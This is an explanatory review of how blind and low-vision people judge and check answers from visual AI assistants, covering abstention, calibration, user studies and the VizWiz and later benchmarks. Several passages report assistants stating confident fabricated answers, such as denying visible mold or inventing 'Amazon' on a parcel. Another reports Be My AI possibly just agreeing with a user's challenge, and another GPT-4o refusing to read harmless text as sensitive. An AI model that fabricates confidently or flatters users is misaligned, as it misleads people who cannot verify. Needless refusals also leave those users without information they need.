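# Trust and abstention in AI assistants for users who cannot verify the answers

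## Why a blind user often cannot check an answer, and what abstaining means

A visual assistant is an app or device that answers questions about what a camera sees. Blind and low-vision people (BLV people, as most of the research calls them) use visual assistants to read labels, identify objects, match clothes and find out what is in a room. Two widely used examples are Seeing AI, which Microsoft makes, and Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app. These assistants make mistakes, and a person who cannot see the label often has no practical way to notice one. An assistant abstains when it does not give the requested answer, for whatever reason. Abstaining prevents some mistakes, but the user must then do without the information or get it somewhere else.

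### Human helpers, captioning apps and conversational models

Before software could answer open questions about a photograph, people answered them. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) described an iPhone app that let a blind person take a photo, speak a question and wait for replies from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Eleven blind people tried it in daily life. The first reply took a little over two minutes on average, and each question cost about seven cents for about three replies. Be My Eyes, a Danish app launched in 2015, connects users with unpaid sighted volunteers by live video call. Its chief executive said in Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* that it has passed ten million volunteers and one million blind and low-vision users.

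Automatic apps developed alongside these services. TapTapSee, from 2012, named the object in a photo. *Microsoft's New iPhone App Helps Blind People 'See' What's Around Them* (Eadicicco, 2017) reported the release of Seeing AI in July 2017. Seeing AI read documents aloud, named products from their barcodes and recognized faces, but Microsoft's *Seeing AI App is Now Available in the iOS app store* labelled its description of whole scenes "experimental". Apps of this generation returned a caption or a transcript, and the user could not ask further questions about the picture. Their accuracy also varied. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reader, read every word correctly on printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces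 such as pill bottles.

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, let blind users have a conversation about a photo. In March 2023, Be My Eyes' *Introducing Be My AI* (2023) announced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, at first called Virtual Volunteer. A user could photograph the inside of a refrigerator, hear what was in it, ask what to cook with those ingredients and get a recipe. Microsoft has since built vision-language models into Seeing AI.

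The best early record of what blind users ask comes from VizWiz Social, a public successor to VizWiz. In one year, 5,329 users sent 40,748 questions through it. *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (Brady, Morris and colleagues, 2013) sorted a random sample of 1,000. In 41% the user wanted an object named, in 24% something described and in 17% some text read; most of the rest had no usable audio. People asked what some pills were, how to microwave a dinner, and whether a baby's head showed a rash. The researchers judged that 78% of the questions asked wholly or mostly for facts, and that 68% needed an answer within ten minutes, although a second rater agreed only loosely on urgency. So most of these questions have an answer that can be wrong, and most leave little time to get a second opinion.

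### Why a wrong answer passes for a right one

A participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked whether some cheese had blue mold. The researchers' app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, replied that no mold was visible, but a friend nearby could see it. Vision-language models write fabricated answers, meaning specific answers that the picture does not support, as fluently as correct ones, so a user often cannot tell them apart by the wording. The app gave wrong or partly wrong replies to about 22% of the answerable follow-up questions in that study. Some of the errors were as small as a dosage of 200 mg where the label listed 100 mg.

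A confident tone does not help users judge an answer either. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports on work by Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues, who used a questionnaire with 106 respondents to find out which tasks matter to BLV people. They then tested 13 publicly available models on such tasks, deliberately including pictures and videos with too little information for a reliable answer. According to Søgaard, the models gave their most confident answers to the hardest questions. The team presented these results in 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, but the results show that a model's confident tone may reveal nothing about whether it had evidence.

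A sighted user can often check an answer by looking. A blind user has to find another way, and *Misfitting With AI* (2024) documents several: trying the app first where a mistake does no harm, using non-visual skills, involving a sighted person, and comparing the answer with a second app's. All of these have gaps. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, point out that touch and smell are little use for distant objects or scenes, and the twelve blind or low-vision people in their experiment caught only about half of an object recognizer's errors. A second app does not always settle the matter. Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, add that the spoken answer is gone by the time the user has brought in another person or device. Some of the aids that developers offer for judging an AI's output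 are themselves visual, such as the heatmaps mentioned in *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026). Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) verified text reading less often than descriptions or locations, even though some text, such as a dosage, is important to get right.

Even when a blind user discovers an error, they may learn little about the assistant. Participants interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera angle or lighting, and had no way to tell whether the photo or the model's prediction was at fault.

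That matters for calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how often the answers are correct. Without it, users may over-rely on the assistant by acting on answers they should have doubted, or under-rely on it by discarding correct ones. People need feedback to calibrate their trust, and someone who never learns of an error, or blames it on the photo, gets none. One interviewee in the same study would double-check anything to do with medicine. This is sensible, but it responds to the stakes rather than the assistant's accuracy, and it doesn't indicate which answers about medicine are wrong. *More Than Just Access* (2026) reviews research reporting that BLV users generally reserve high-stakes tasks for a human they trust, and judge how far to rely on a system by how clearly it communicates its confidence. Judging by expressed confidence only works if the assistant sounds less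 confident when it is guessing than when it knows the answer.

### Answering, hedging, declining and passing on

One VizWiz user photographed an oven and asked for its temperature. Of the three workers who replied, two answered 400 and 450, which cannot both be right. The third wrote "it looks like 425 degrees but the image is difficult to see", which is a hedged answer, a best guess with a statement of doubt. When a user asked about the color of a pillow, another worker wrote "I can't tell." This is abstention for lack of evidence, which means declining to answer because the picture or the answerer's ability is not good enough. Bigham and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it accurately explained why the photo could not settle the question. Some questions are unanswerable, meaning that the picture does not contain enough information to answer them, and for those an explanation is the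 best reply available.

AI assistants introduced the policy refusal, where the model declines because of a rule on content, such as privacy, although it could answer from the photo. For example, the developer may not want the assistant to describe a face or read out a private letter. Finally, in a hand-off, the assistant passes the question to a sighted person or another source. In 2023, Be My Eyes promised that whenever its new tool could not answer, it would automatically offer to connect the user to a volunteer.

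*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in text-only models, groups all of these forms of declining together and counts a hedge as partial abstention. It distinguishes three reasons for abstaining: the question may have no answer, the model may not know enough, or a reply may conflict with human values such as privacy and safety. The reason determines what the user should do next, because a sharper photo may fix a lack of evidence but won't change a policy refusal. In the diary study, GPT-4o declined to read text mostly because it classed the content as potentially sensitive, and when the text was unreadable it still tried to give a confident-sounding answer. A user who took each refusal as a sign of a blurry photo would usually have retaken the photo unnecessarily.

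### Counting good and bad abstentions

Suppose a user asks an assistant ten questions about photos, and the photos contain the answers to only six of them.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 answerable questions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 unanswerable questions | (none possible) | 2 | 2 |

Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were justified. The assistant abstained three times and was justified twice, so its precision is 2/3, or 67%. Abstention recall is the share of questions where the assistant should have abstained and did. It abstained on 2 of 4 such questions, so its recall is 50%. Coverage is the share of all questions that it answered, which is 7 of 10. Three of those seven answers were wrong. The top row shows a wrongful abstention, because the assistant could have answered that question correctly.

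Papers count recall differently. Wen and colleagues say a model should also have abstained on any answerable question it got wrong. This adds the one error in the top row to the denominator and lowers recall to 2/5, or 40%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the simpler count and reports wrongful abstention separately, as a share of the answerable questions (1/6 in the example).

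None of these numbers is enough alone, because an assistant that never abstains has perfect coverage but zero recall, and one that always abstains has the reverse. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore measures risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, separately from coverage, and compares systems at equal coverage. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests language models on text questions, many of them unanswerable. Most models had precision close to 1 on most of its datasets, so they rarely abstained without cause, but their recall was much lower. OpenAI's o1 had an average recall of 0.66, and a version of DeepSeek R1 with the highest average accuracy of all, 0.81, had a recall of 0.46. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the results show that accurate answers did not automatically come with good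 abstention.

### When answering beats abstaining

Whether an assistant should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on what happens to the user if it is wrong or abstains. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *b* the gain from a right answer, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. Let *u* be the chance that the user catches an error before acting on it, and *k* the loss from a caught error, such as the time it takes to sort it out. Let *a* be the loss from abstaining, which leaves the user to go without the answer or find it elsewhere.

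A wrong answer then costs, on average,

*X* = (1 − *u*)*L* + *uk*.

Answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*X*, and abstaining is worth −*a*. Answering is the better choice when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*X* > −*a*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*b* + *X*) > *X* − *a*, and so the assistant should answer when

*p* > (*X* − *a*) / (*b* + *X*).

In an invented example, *b* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *L* = 20, so acting on a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as a right answer is good. That ratio might fit a question about an allergen.

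| User's situation | *u* | *a* | *X* | Answer when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches nearly every error | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.475 | 0.39 |
| Catches half of errors, can easily ask someone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.25 | 0.87 |
| Catches half of errors, has nobody to ask | 0.5 | 3 | 10.25 | 0.64 |

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about a particular photo. It should answer the user who can check. It should abstain for the user who catches half of the errors and has a sighted partner in the next room, but answer the user who also catches half of the errors and lives alone. The model should be more confident before answering someone who can't check, but it can be less confident if that person has no other source. BLV people often can't check and have no other source, so neither "always answer" nor "when in doubt, decline" can be the right policy for all of them.

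The threshold for answering is lower for the person living alone, but both options are still poor. At *p* = 0.7 the answer is worth about −2.4 and abstention −3. A hand-off that works would help more than any adjustment of the threshold, because it reduces *a* directly. A hedge reduces *u* by prompting the user to check, so it does nothing for someone who has no means of checking. A policy refusal does not depend on *p*, and it leaves the user with the loss *a*.

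The stakes affect the threshold as much as the user's circumstances do. With *L* = 1 instead of 20, perhaps for the color of a wall, the user who catches half of errors and can easily ask someone should get an answer whenever *p* exceeds 0.14. The rule treats *u* as fixed, but in practice a user will catch an absurd answer far more often than a dosage that is off by one digit. It also leaves out how a caught error affects later trust.

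Some proposals for testing language models use the same logic but leave out the user's circumstances. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests stating a confidence target *t* in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points when *t* = 0.9. Setting *b* = 1, *a* = 0 and *X* = *t*/(1 − *t*) in the rule above gives *p* > *t*. The paper concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but calls this impractical for a general test because harms differ with the application and the group of users. This is less of a problem for an assistant made for BLV people, because its group of users is known.

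All of this depends on a reliable value of *p*, but the model can only estimate it. The estimate is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right at 0.9 when it is really 0.7, and the user catches half of errors and could easily ask someone else. The estimate is above the threshold of 0.87, so the assistant answers, and the user is about 2.4 worse off on average, compared with 0.5 if the assistant had abstained.

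Such misjudgments are a real possibility. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but models may lose this calibration in the later training that turns them into assistants. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes training models with a scoring rule equivalent to the one above, and cautions that the rule rewards good abstention but does not ensure that a model knows its true chance of success. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. When its instructions set a threshold, it gave its own confidence too little weight, so that one extra point of confidence offset only about two thirds of a point of threshold. A 39% cut-off suits the user in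 the first row of the table, who catches 19 errors in 20, but it is less than half of what it should be for someone who catches half of the errors and could easily have asked another person.

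## How blind people find errors, and how many they miss

Whether an assistant should answer depends heavily on how likely its user is to catch an error. Interviews and diary studies describe how blind people look for errors, and a small experiment measured how many they find.

*Misfitting With AI* has the most detailed interviews. Rahaf Alharbi and colleagues spoke to 26 people in the United States in September and October 2023. All but one were totally blind, and all used visual assistance apps at least weekly. Before the interview, each participant sent in three examples from their own use, ranging from answers they felt sure of to answers they doubted. Everyone used Seeing AI, and only seven had Be My AI, which was then open only to testers. The interviews are therefore mostly about apps that read text aloud or name an object, but later studies of vision-language models found that people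 checked answers in many of the same ways.

### Ways of checking

Hong and Kacorri began their study by interviewing their twelve participants about each app they used, and in 9 of 20 cases the person never verified the output. Some trusted it, like the man who believes Seeing AI when it identifies a $5 bill. Others notice errors in optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a photo of text into text, as they listen, because the errors follow patterns. For example, OCR often reads the letter *m* as *rn*, so that a web address ends in "dot corn". One participant corrects this without thinking, and another who heard "Heetos" was pretty sure it meant Cheetos. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a person is trusting the output or noticing errors while listening. Another man said Seeing AI sometimes gets the name of a canned soup wrong, but not wrong enough for him to count it as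 an error.

For less obvious errors, people need something to compare the answer with. Many of Alharbi's participants learned how the apps behaved by trying them where they already knew the right answer. One used Be My AI in a bar they visited often, and it listed brands that the bar did not sell. The participant thought the app had recognized one tequila and made up another that was likely to be beside it. A test like this teaches a user which kinds of answer to distrust, but it can't show whether a particular answer in an unfamiliar bar is right.

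Touch and hearing help blind people check answers about things they own. One participant shakes cans, because beans and tomatoes sound different. An app described another participant's groceries as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but the participant felt cellophane stretched over the outside, as on a pack of meat, and knew it was corn on the cob. A third rejected Seeing AI's description of a dress shirt as "light blue" because the material felt like that of the lavender one. All three had handled these things before, and the alternatives felt or sounded different.

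Participants also asked sighted people, often in passing. One had used Be My AI in a school staff room and doubted its mention of a vending machine, having never come across one in a staff lounge. They waited until some colleagues had finished talking, asked them, and found that the machine was there. Another asks paratransit drivers what color their shirt is. When the matter is important, people plan ahead and go to someone they trust. One participant compared several answers with a sighted partner's reading and learned that OCR does badly on colorful packaging, which helps when the partner is out.

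Other participants compared the results of different apps and devices. One reads letters from college with Seeing AI and again with a portable scanner. Comparison did not always help. When one participant tried both TapTapSee and Seeing AI on an object, one app identified it as a clock and the other as a hat, and the participant could not tell which was right. Another knew that Be My AI had given the buttons of a grill in the wrong order, but could not check with Seeing AI, which is built to read text, because the buttons were marked with symbols. The better checks did not rely on a camera. When Be My AI read out the extension number of a participant's office phone, the participant dialed it to see whether the phone would ring, and reached the school counselor instead.

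A barcode is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the AI recognizing the package. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* scans the barcode first, and if it gives "beans", listens for whether the AI also describes beans. Another takes three or four photos from different angles and believes the answer if it comes back the same three times. Matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that confuses two similar packages may confuse them from every angle. Developers can automate the comparison by showing users where several AI descriptions differ, as *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) does.

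Conversational assistants also let blind people check an answer by challenging it. *Say It My Way* followed 11 blind people who used Be My AI for ten days after a lab session. Be My AI told one of them that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90. He asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the assistant agreed. He was right, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had reanalyzed the picture or just agreed with him. Be My AI can also repeat an error when challenged. It described the white cane of one of Alharbi's participants as a hiking pole, and did so again after the participant asked whether it was a cane. An assistant's reply to a challenge is therefore poor evidence, especially when the question contains the answer the user hopes for.

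When none of these checks would work, some people did not ask at all. Alharbi's participants avoided using the apps to find dropped items, describe pictures, or check clothes for stains. They still used them for documents, where the apps also made many errors, because the context usually revealed the mistakes. This caution may have eased as the assistants improved. One man in *Say It My Way* used Be My AI to check for stains while getting ready to go out, though he could verify the answer no better than Alharbi's participants could. He wanted to hear only that there was no stain.

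### An experiment that counted missed errors

In all of these accounts, people can only describe the errors they noticed. To count the errors people miss, Hong and Kacorri had their twelve participants, aged 32 to 70, test an app at home on 15 packaged groceries. Several felt alike, such as Coke and Diet Coke, or two flavors of LaCroix sparkling water. Participants first heard a list of all 15. They then picked up an item at random, photographed it, heard a label, and said whether the label was right and how certain they were. They went through all the items twice, in different orders, for 30 trials each.

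The researchers built the app, called URCam, for the experiment. They used InceptionV3, an image classifier much older than today's vision-language models, and trained it further on 3,375 photos taken by blind people. URCam returned one of the 15 names, or "Don't know" if its confidence in the best name was below 0.4 or its confidence was spread too evenly across the names.

About three quarters of the labels were right. On average, participants recognized 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. The table shows the average number of labels per participant and how often they were certain or very certain of their judgment.

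| | Accepted by the participant | Rejected by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Label was right | 21.8 (certain in 90%) | 0.8 (certain in 40%) |
| Label was wrong | 3.7 (certain in 84%) | 3.2 (certain in 76%) |

If participants had accepted every label, about 23% of what they believed would have been wrong. Checking reduced this to about 14%, but they felt nearly as sure about the wrong labels they accepted as about the right ones. Eight of the twelve disagreed that finding the errors had been difficult.

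Participants did no better on the second attempt. They found 51% of the errors the first time and 46% the second, a difference that was not statistically significant, and they decided faster, in 4.2 seconds rather than 6.8. Repetition did make some of them less sure. Hearing the labels again can reveal that something is wrong without showing which answer is right. One woman heard the same label for two similar items on the first attempt and different labels on the second, and no longer knew what to believe. Another participant caught an error only because URCam had labeled both LaCroix cans apricot.

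URCam also abstained when its confidence was low. On average, it returned "Don't know" at least once in about 8 of the 30 trials, often twice in a row, and participants usually responded by turning the object to show the camera another side. The errors they still had to find were in answers that had passed URCam's confidence test, so an assistant that abstains when its confidence is low still leaves its users with high-confidence errors.

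URCam's error rate is not a good estimate of a current assistant's. The share of errors that people caught is more likely to carry over, because two cans that feel the same will feel the same whichever model names them, but it may not stay at half. People might catch more errors at home, where they usually know what they bought and most things in the kitchen are easier to tell apart than the study's groceries. They might catch fewer in a shop, where they wouldn't have the participants' advantage of knowing there were errors to look for and having heard every possible answer in advance. The study also had only twelve participants, who varied widely, and at least one relied partly on remaining vision.

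### Absurd errors and plausible ones

Some blind users caught errors because the AI's answer contradicted something they already knew. One respondent to the survey behind the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medicine, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The respondent knew at once that this was wrong because a tube contains no tablets. One of the women in *Say It My Way* asked for the expiration date on a bag of salad, heard "February 2024", and knew that the salad couldn't be that old.

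An error can be hard to catch when it is plausible and the user knows nothing that contradicts it. In the diary study, an assistant gave a dosage of 200 mg for a label that listed 100 mg, and the user had asked for exactly that kind of answer. Seeing AI read the date "10/01" on a work document to one of Alharbi's participants as October 1st. It meant January 10th, but October 1st was also a plausible deadline. Several participants in *Say It My Way* accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to verify. Hildebrandt gives the example of a person with a visual impairment holding two almost identical medicine boxes. The person can't tell the boxes apart by touch, and either name would be plausible.

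Omissions are even harder to notice, because the user hears fluent text with nothing to mark the gap. The Seeing AI app read one of Alharbi's participants the questions on a form but didn't mention the checkboxes or answer blanks. When a woman in *Say It My Way* used Be My AI to read a large restaurant menu, it repeatedly left out sections. She thought it should have listed the section headings first so she could ask about each in turn.

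An average such as "half of errors caught" therefore combines errors that people almost always catch with errors that they almost never do. This mix may also explain why so many people find the task easy. Someone who caught "Heetos" and the February salad remembers those errors but has no memory of the ones they missed. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants said of Be My Eyes, "if they're wrong, I know they're wrong". Another said that if Seeing AI were wrong, she wouldn't know.

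Evidence from everyday use also depends on users noticing errors. Participants in *Say It My Way* logged 363 interactions in their diaries and reported at least 286 as successful, but a user who believes a wrong microwave setting would also report a success.

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *AI and Its Use as Assistive Technology for People with Disabilities*, analyzed the 622 respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey who used AI to describe pictures or read text. Of the 290 BLV users, 21% reported that the AI had made a mistake that hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Part of the gap may come from how often people use the tools, since 51% of the BLV users used them every day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman add that BLV people more often use them for financial and medical information. So the survey can't separate the effect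 of being unable to check answers from the effect of asking more often and about more serious things. It does set a lower limit on the problem, because people can't report mistakes they never discovered. The person whose tax forms an AI tool had misread could report the error because they had checked with a human, which also prevented serious errors in the filing.

In the survey, disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call AI descriptions of pictures "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but less likely to say the same of AI captions of speech (50% against 59%). The American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* suggests that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors. The survey results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because neither comparison isolates the people who couldn't check. More than a third of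 the disabled description users were sighted, and only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing.

### What it costs to manage errors alone

Alharbi and colleagues treat blind people's checking as real expertise, and their participants' accounts support this. Experienced users know which kinds of text an app garbles and which tasks it can't do, but beginners may not. In *Say It My Way*, a woman using this kind of assistant for the first time saw no problem in trusting it, and another participant trusted readings of packages, assuming the app would not invent information. Experienced users can manage errors by themselves when words are garbled, when familiar belongings differ to the touch, or when a claim conflicts with what they know. With digits, settings, dates and unfamiliar products, experience may make them suspicious, but it doesn't give them the right answer.

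*More Than Just Access*, an interview study of 19 blind and low-vision people, reports that participants could check an assistant's answers most easily when they already knew the subject. One caught a measurement error this way, although the assistant had given no sign of doubt. But people often turn to an assistant because they lack that knowledge, so they are least able to check its answers when they most need to. The twelve participants in Hong and Kacorri's experiment did not improve on their second try, although a single session can't show whether they would improve over months of use.

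Checking takes time even when it succeeds. Taking three or four photos of each can is a lot of work for a whole shopping bag. In the *Say It My Way* diaries, the median reply was 160 words long, compared with 10 for the user's input, and screen reader users have to listen to those replies. One woman in the study broke her questions into small steps, which she found slow but thought was the only way to be sure of the answer. In 24 of the diary interactions, people went through a median of more than ten rounds, with mixed results.

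Checking an answer can also reduce privacy, because whoever verifies a bank statement gets to read it, whether a relative, a volunteer or the company behind a second app. In Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis, 60% of users said they would rather have an AI than a human read sensitive information, as long as the tool did not save or share the images. If the tool shared images with a tech company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users still preferred the AI. One of Alharbi's participants limited what a photo of a utility bill revealed by asking their father where to point the camera, so that it would show the amount due but not the account number. This worked because the bill always has the same layout.

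Participants in *More Than Just Access* valued being able to ask family and friends for less help, and they kept human help for high-stakes questions. That is reasonable, but the user has to know in advance which questions are high-stakes. Someone who asks what flavor a snack is may not be thinking about an allergen on the label. The paper also points out that this arrangement leaves the user, rather than the system, to identify failures. Asking a person works only if someone is available and the assistant has not already acted on its mistake. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* raises this second problem for AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. A user can't check an agent's scheduling decision by taking several photos, and calling a volunteer is too late once the agent has sent the message or confirmed the purchase.

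### What users asked for

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) notes that most platforms offer BLV people little help in understanding errors, such as a confidence rate or several likely descriptions. Alharbi and colleagues asked their participants about confidence ratings, and opinions differed. One, whose app had identified their cat as a "rattlesnake", would have preferred "10% rattlesnake", which at least hints that something about the fur misled the app. Another wanted a percentage for documents, so that they would know to find a person to read the page if it was low. A third preferred words such as "less certain", placed at the doubtful spot in the text. This would be more useful than one number for a whole letter, because it shows the user which line to ask someone about.

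Other participants saw little point in such information. One argued that an app has no original to compare its reading with, so it can't calculate its accuracy. That is true of any single page, but a developer can test over many pages whether the app's confidence is calibrated. Users would still have to trust the developer's result. Another participant was too busy for explanations and only wanted to know whether the system was working. A third, thinking of AI that misjudges people's race, did not care why it got things wrong and wanted someone to fix it. Experiments on the wording of warnings have since tested what people do with such information, rather than whether they say they want it.

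Participants also wanted to dispute an answer, as they would with a sighted helper. If a person says that something is blue, one explained, you can ask whether it is dark blue or light blue. Seeing AI did not allow this at the time, but Be My AI did. The participant with the wrong phone extension typed in a correction, got an apology, and felt able to improve the system, though Alharbi and colleagues warn that it does not always learn from such corrections. One participant would find it maddening to be asked for feedback after every scan, and another regarded writing feedback as work that companies should pay for.

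The most practical request was for help with the camera. Seeing AI's document mode announced which edges of the page were visible, but people had to work out which way to move the phone and how far. They wanted to hear "move left", or "rotate" for a bottle. Respondents to the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey were still asking for such directions. In *Say It My Way*, Be My AI mostly gave general advice, such as holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit, though the usual problem was that the object was out of focus or partly outside the frame.

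Better photos would prevent many failures, though not all. In about 16% of the diary interactions in *Say It My Way*, the first photo did not show what the user needed to know. Participants solved about two thirds of these cases by sending more photos. The rest, 5% of all interactions, remained unanswerable.

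## VizWiz and later tests with pictures that do not contain the answer

To abstain for lack of evidence, an assistant has to tell photos that contain the answer from photos that don't. Researchers test this on collections of photos and questions in which people have marked the questions that can't be answered from the photo. The best-known collection consists of photos and questions that blind people sent to the VizWiz app. Most later collections use photos taken by people who aren't blind.

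### From an app to a dataset

The public version of VizWiz appeared in May 2011. Over four years, 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions, and they agreed to share 48,169 of them. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how these records became a dataset of 31,173 spoken questions, each with the photo its user had taken. Crowd workers transcribed the recordings so that no voice would identify anyone, and the research team dropped 7,477 recordings with fewer than two words. The workers, and then two specialists on the team, also removed photos that could reveal who had asked, including ones that showed faces, addressed mail, prescriptions or financial statements. This removed many of the documents on which a mistake would do the most harm.

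Ten workers in the United States then gave new answers to each question. The researchers told them that blind people had taken the photos and asked for a brief phrase rather than a full sentence. The workers were to write "unsuitable image" if a photo was too poor to use, for example all black or badly blurred, and "unanswerable" if the photo was usable but did not contain the answer. About 28% of the questions were unanswerable for one of these two reasons. These questions included whom a letter was for, what temperature an oven was set to, and what type of pills the user was holding.

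### What a majority label hides

Researchers use VizWiz for two tests. In the answering test, a program's reply earns a third of a mark for each worker who gave the same answer, up to one mark. "Unanswerable" is scored like any other answer, so a program that always wrote it would earn marks on a large share of the questions without using the photos.

In the answerability test, the program scores how likely each question is to be unanswerable, and the researchers rank the questions from most to least likely. The usual measure is average precision. At each unanswerable question in the ranking, the researchers calculate the share of questions up to and including it that are unanswerable, then average these shares. If four questions are ranked in the order unanswerable, answerable, unanswerable, answerable, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking scores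 about the same as the share of unanswerable questions in the dataset, which is 0.28 on VizWiz. If the test instead measures how well the program identifies answerable questions, a random ranking scores about 0.72, so a score of 0.75 is far above chance in the first case but barely above it in the second.

Both tests lose information when the workers disagree. Suppose a user photographs a box of cold medicine and asks what it is, and six workers write "unanswerable" while four write "night time". The answerability test uses the majority label, "unanswerable", so it treats the photo the same as one that is completely black. The label doesn't show whether the four workers read the words or guessed from the color of the box. In the answering test, "unanswerable" and "night time" both get full marks, because at least three workers gave each.

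The difference between these replies matters to the person holding the box, because night-time cold medicine often causes drowsiness. The most useful reply would probably be a hedged answer, such as "The label may read 'night time', but the print is blurred and a closer photo would help." Workers who had to write a brief phrase could not give such an answer, but VizWiz-LF, a later collection of longer answers to VizWiz questions, allows these explanations.

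### Questions made unanswerable on purpose

Blind users asked unanswerable questions unintentionally. Most other datasets began with sharp photos from the web and questions that fitted them, so researchers who wanted unanswerable questions had to create them. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) describes two of their methods. The simpler one pairs a photo with a question about another photo, so the question is usually unrelated to the picture. The more careful one starts with a question such as "Why is the ground wet?" and looks for a photo similar to the original in which the ground is dry.

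A VizWiz user who asks about an oven has generally photographed it, or tried to, but the photo may not show a detail such as the position of the dial. Davis lists thirteen reasons why a question about a picture can be unanswerable, including details too small to see, objects hidden behind other objects, and false premises. Low-quality photos are common in VizWiz but almost absent from web-based datasets. Davis recommends responding to a false premise by denying it ("There's no horse in the picture") and to a bad photo by saying that there is a problem with the picture.

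Questions that researchers deliberately make unanswerable can also contain clues that they are unanswerable. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, checked three such datasets by training a small classifier to predict answerability from either the question or the picture alone. On MM-UPD, the question alone was enough for 90% accuracy. In one part of TUBench, where the researchers had blanked out cells in tables, the picture alone was enough for 99.7%. On UNK-VQA, neither did much better than guessing. A model can therefore do well on some of these tests by picking up traces of how the researchers made the questions, which does not help it with photos that users take themselves.

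### Videos filmed by blind people

The study behind Hildebrandt's article used real recordings, but the researchers wrote the questions. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) found that 87% of their 106 survey respondents used AI as a visual assistant or would do so. Most of the others said they would not, citing concerns about accuracy or reliability, or the lack of a personal touch.

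The team then chose 98 videos that also showed other objects from ORBIT, a collection that blind and low-vision people had filmed of their own belongings. Three authors wrote nine questions for each video, 882 in all. A third of the questions asked for descriptions, such as the color of some sandals, and another third asked where things were. The rest asked about items or details that the video did not show, and the expected reply was that there was not enough information. Another language model graded the replies.

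Seven open models scored between 56.0% and 78.2% on the descriptions and between 46.3% and 64.1% on the locations, but between 7.7% and 17.7% on the questions about missing items. LLaVA-Video, which scored highest on the descriptions, scored lowest on the questions about missing items. In one example, a model was asked what was written on a parcel and replied "Amazon", although the video did not show it.

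These scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were, though nothing excuses the answer "Amazon". The instructions for writing the questions listed "Is there an X in the image?" as unanswerable, with "not enough information" as the required reply. If the item isn't there, "no" is a good answer and the kind Davis recommends, but the grader may have marked it wrong.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried instructing the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video did not settle the question. They report in appendix D.4 that every model improved on the missing items, but most still scored 50% or less. MiniCPM-V 2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision improved far more, but then gave the same reply to questions they could have answered. All seven models are small and date from 2024 or the start of 2025, so their scores are out of date. The newer studies also find a trade-off between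 fabricated answers and wrongful abstention.

### Photos a sighted person can read and a model can't

Blind photographers face problems besides missing objects, and *It's trained by non-disabled people* measures how poor photos affect the naming of household products. Its survey covered 86 blind and low-vision people, two thirds of whom said they would most often use AI to read a food label or identify an unknown item at home. The error respondents met most often was a missing detail, such as a brand name or an ingredient.

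The researchers then drew 1,859 product photos from VizWiz, labeled the faults in each, and tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B on them. The best model was right on 98% of the photos without faults. GPT-4.1 did best on photos with faults such as blur, rotation or bad framing. It was right on 75% of these, and on 69% of those with more than one fault. The models had more trouble with round cans and nutrition panels.

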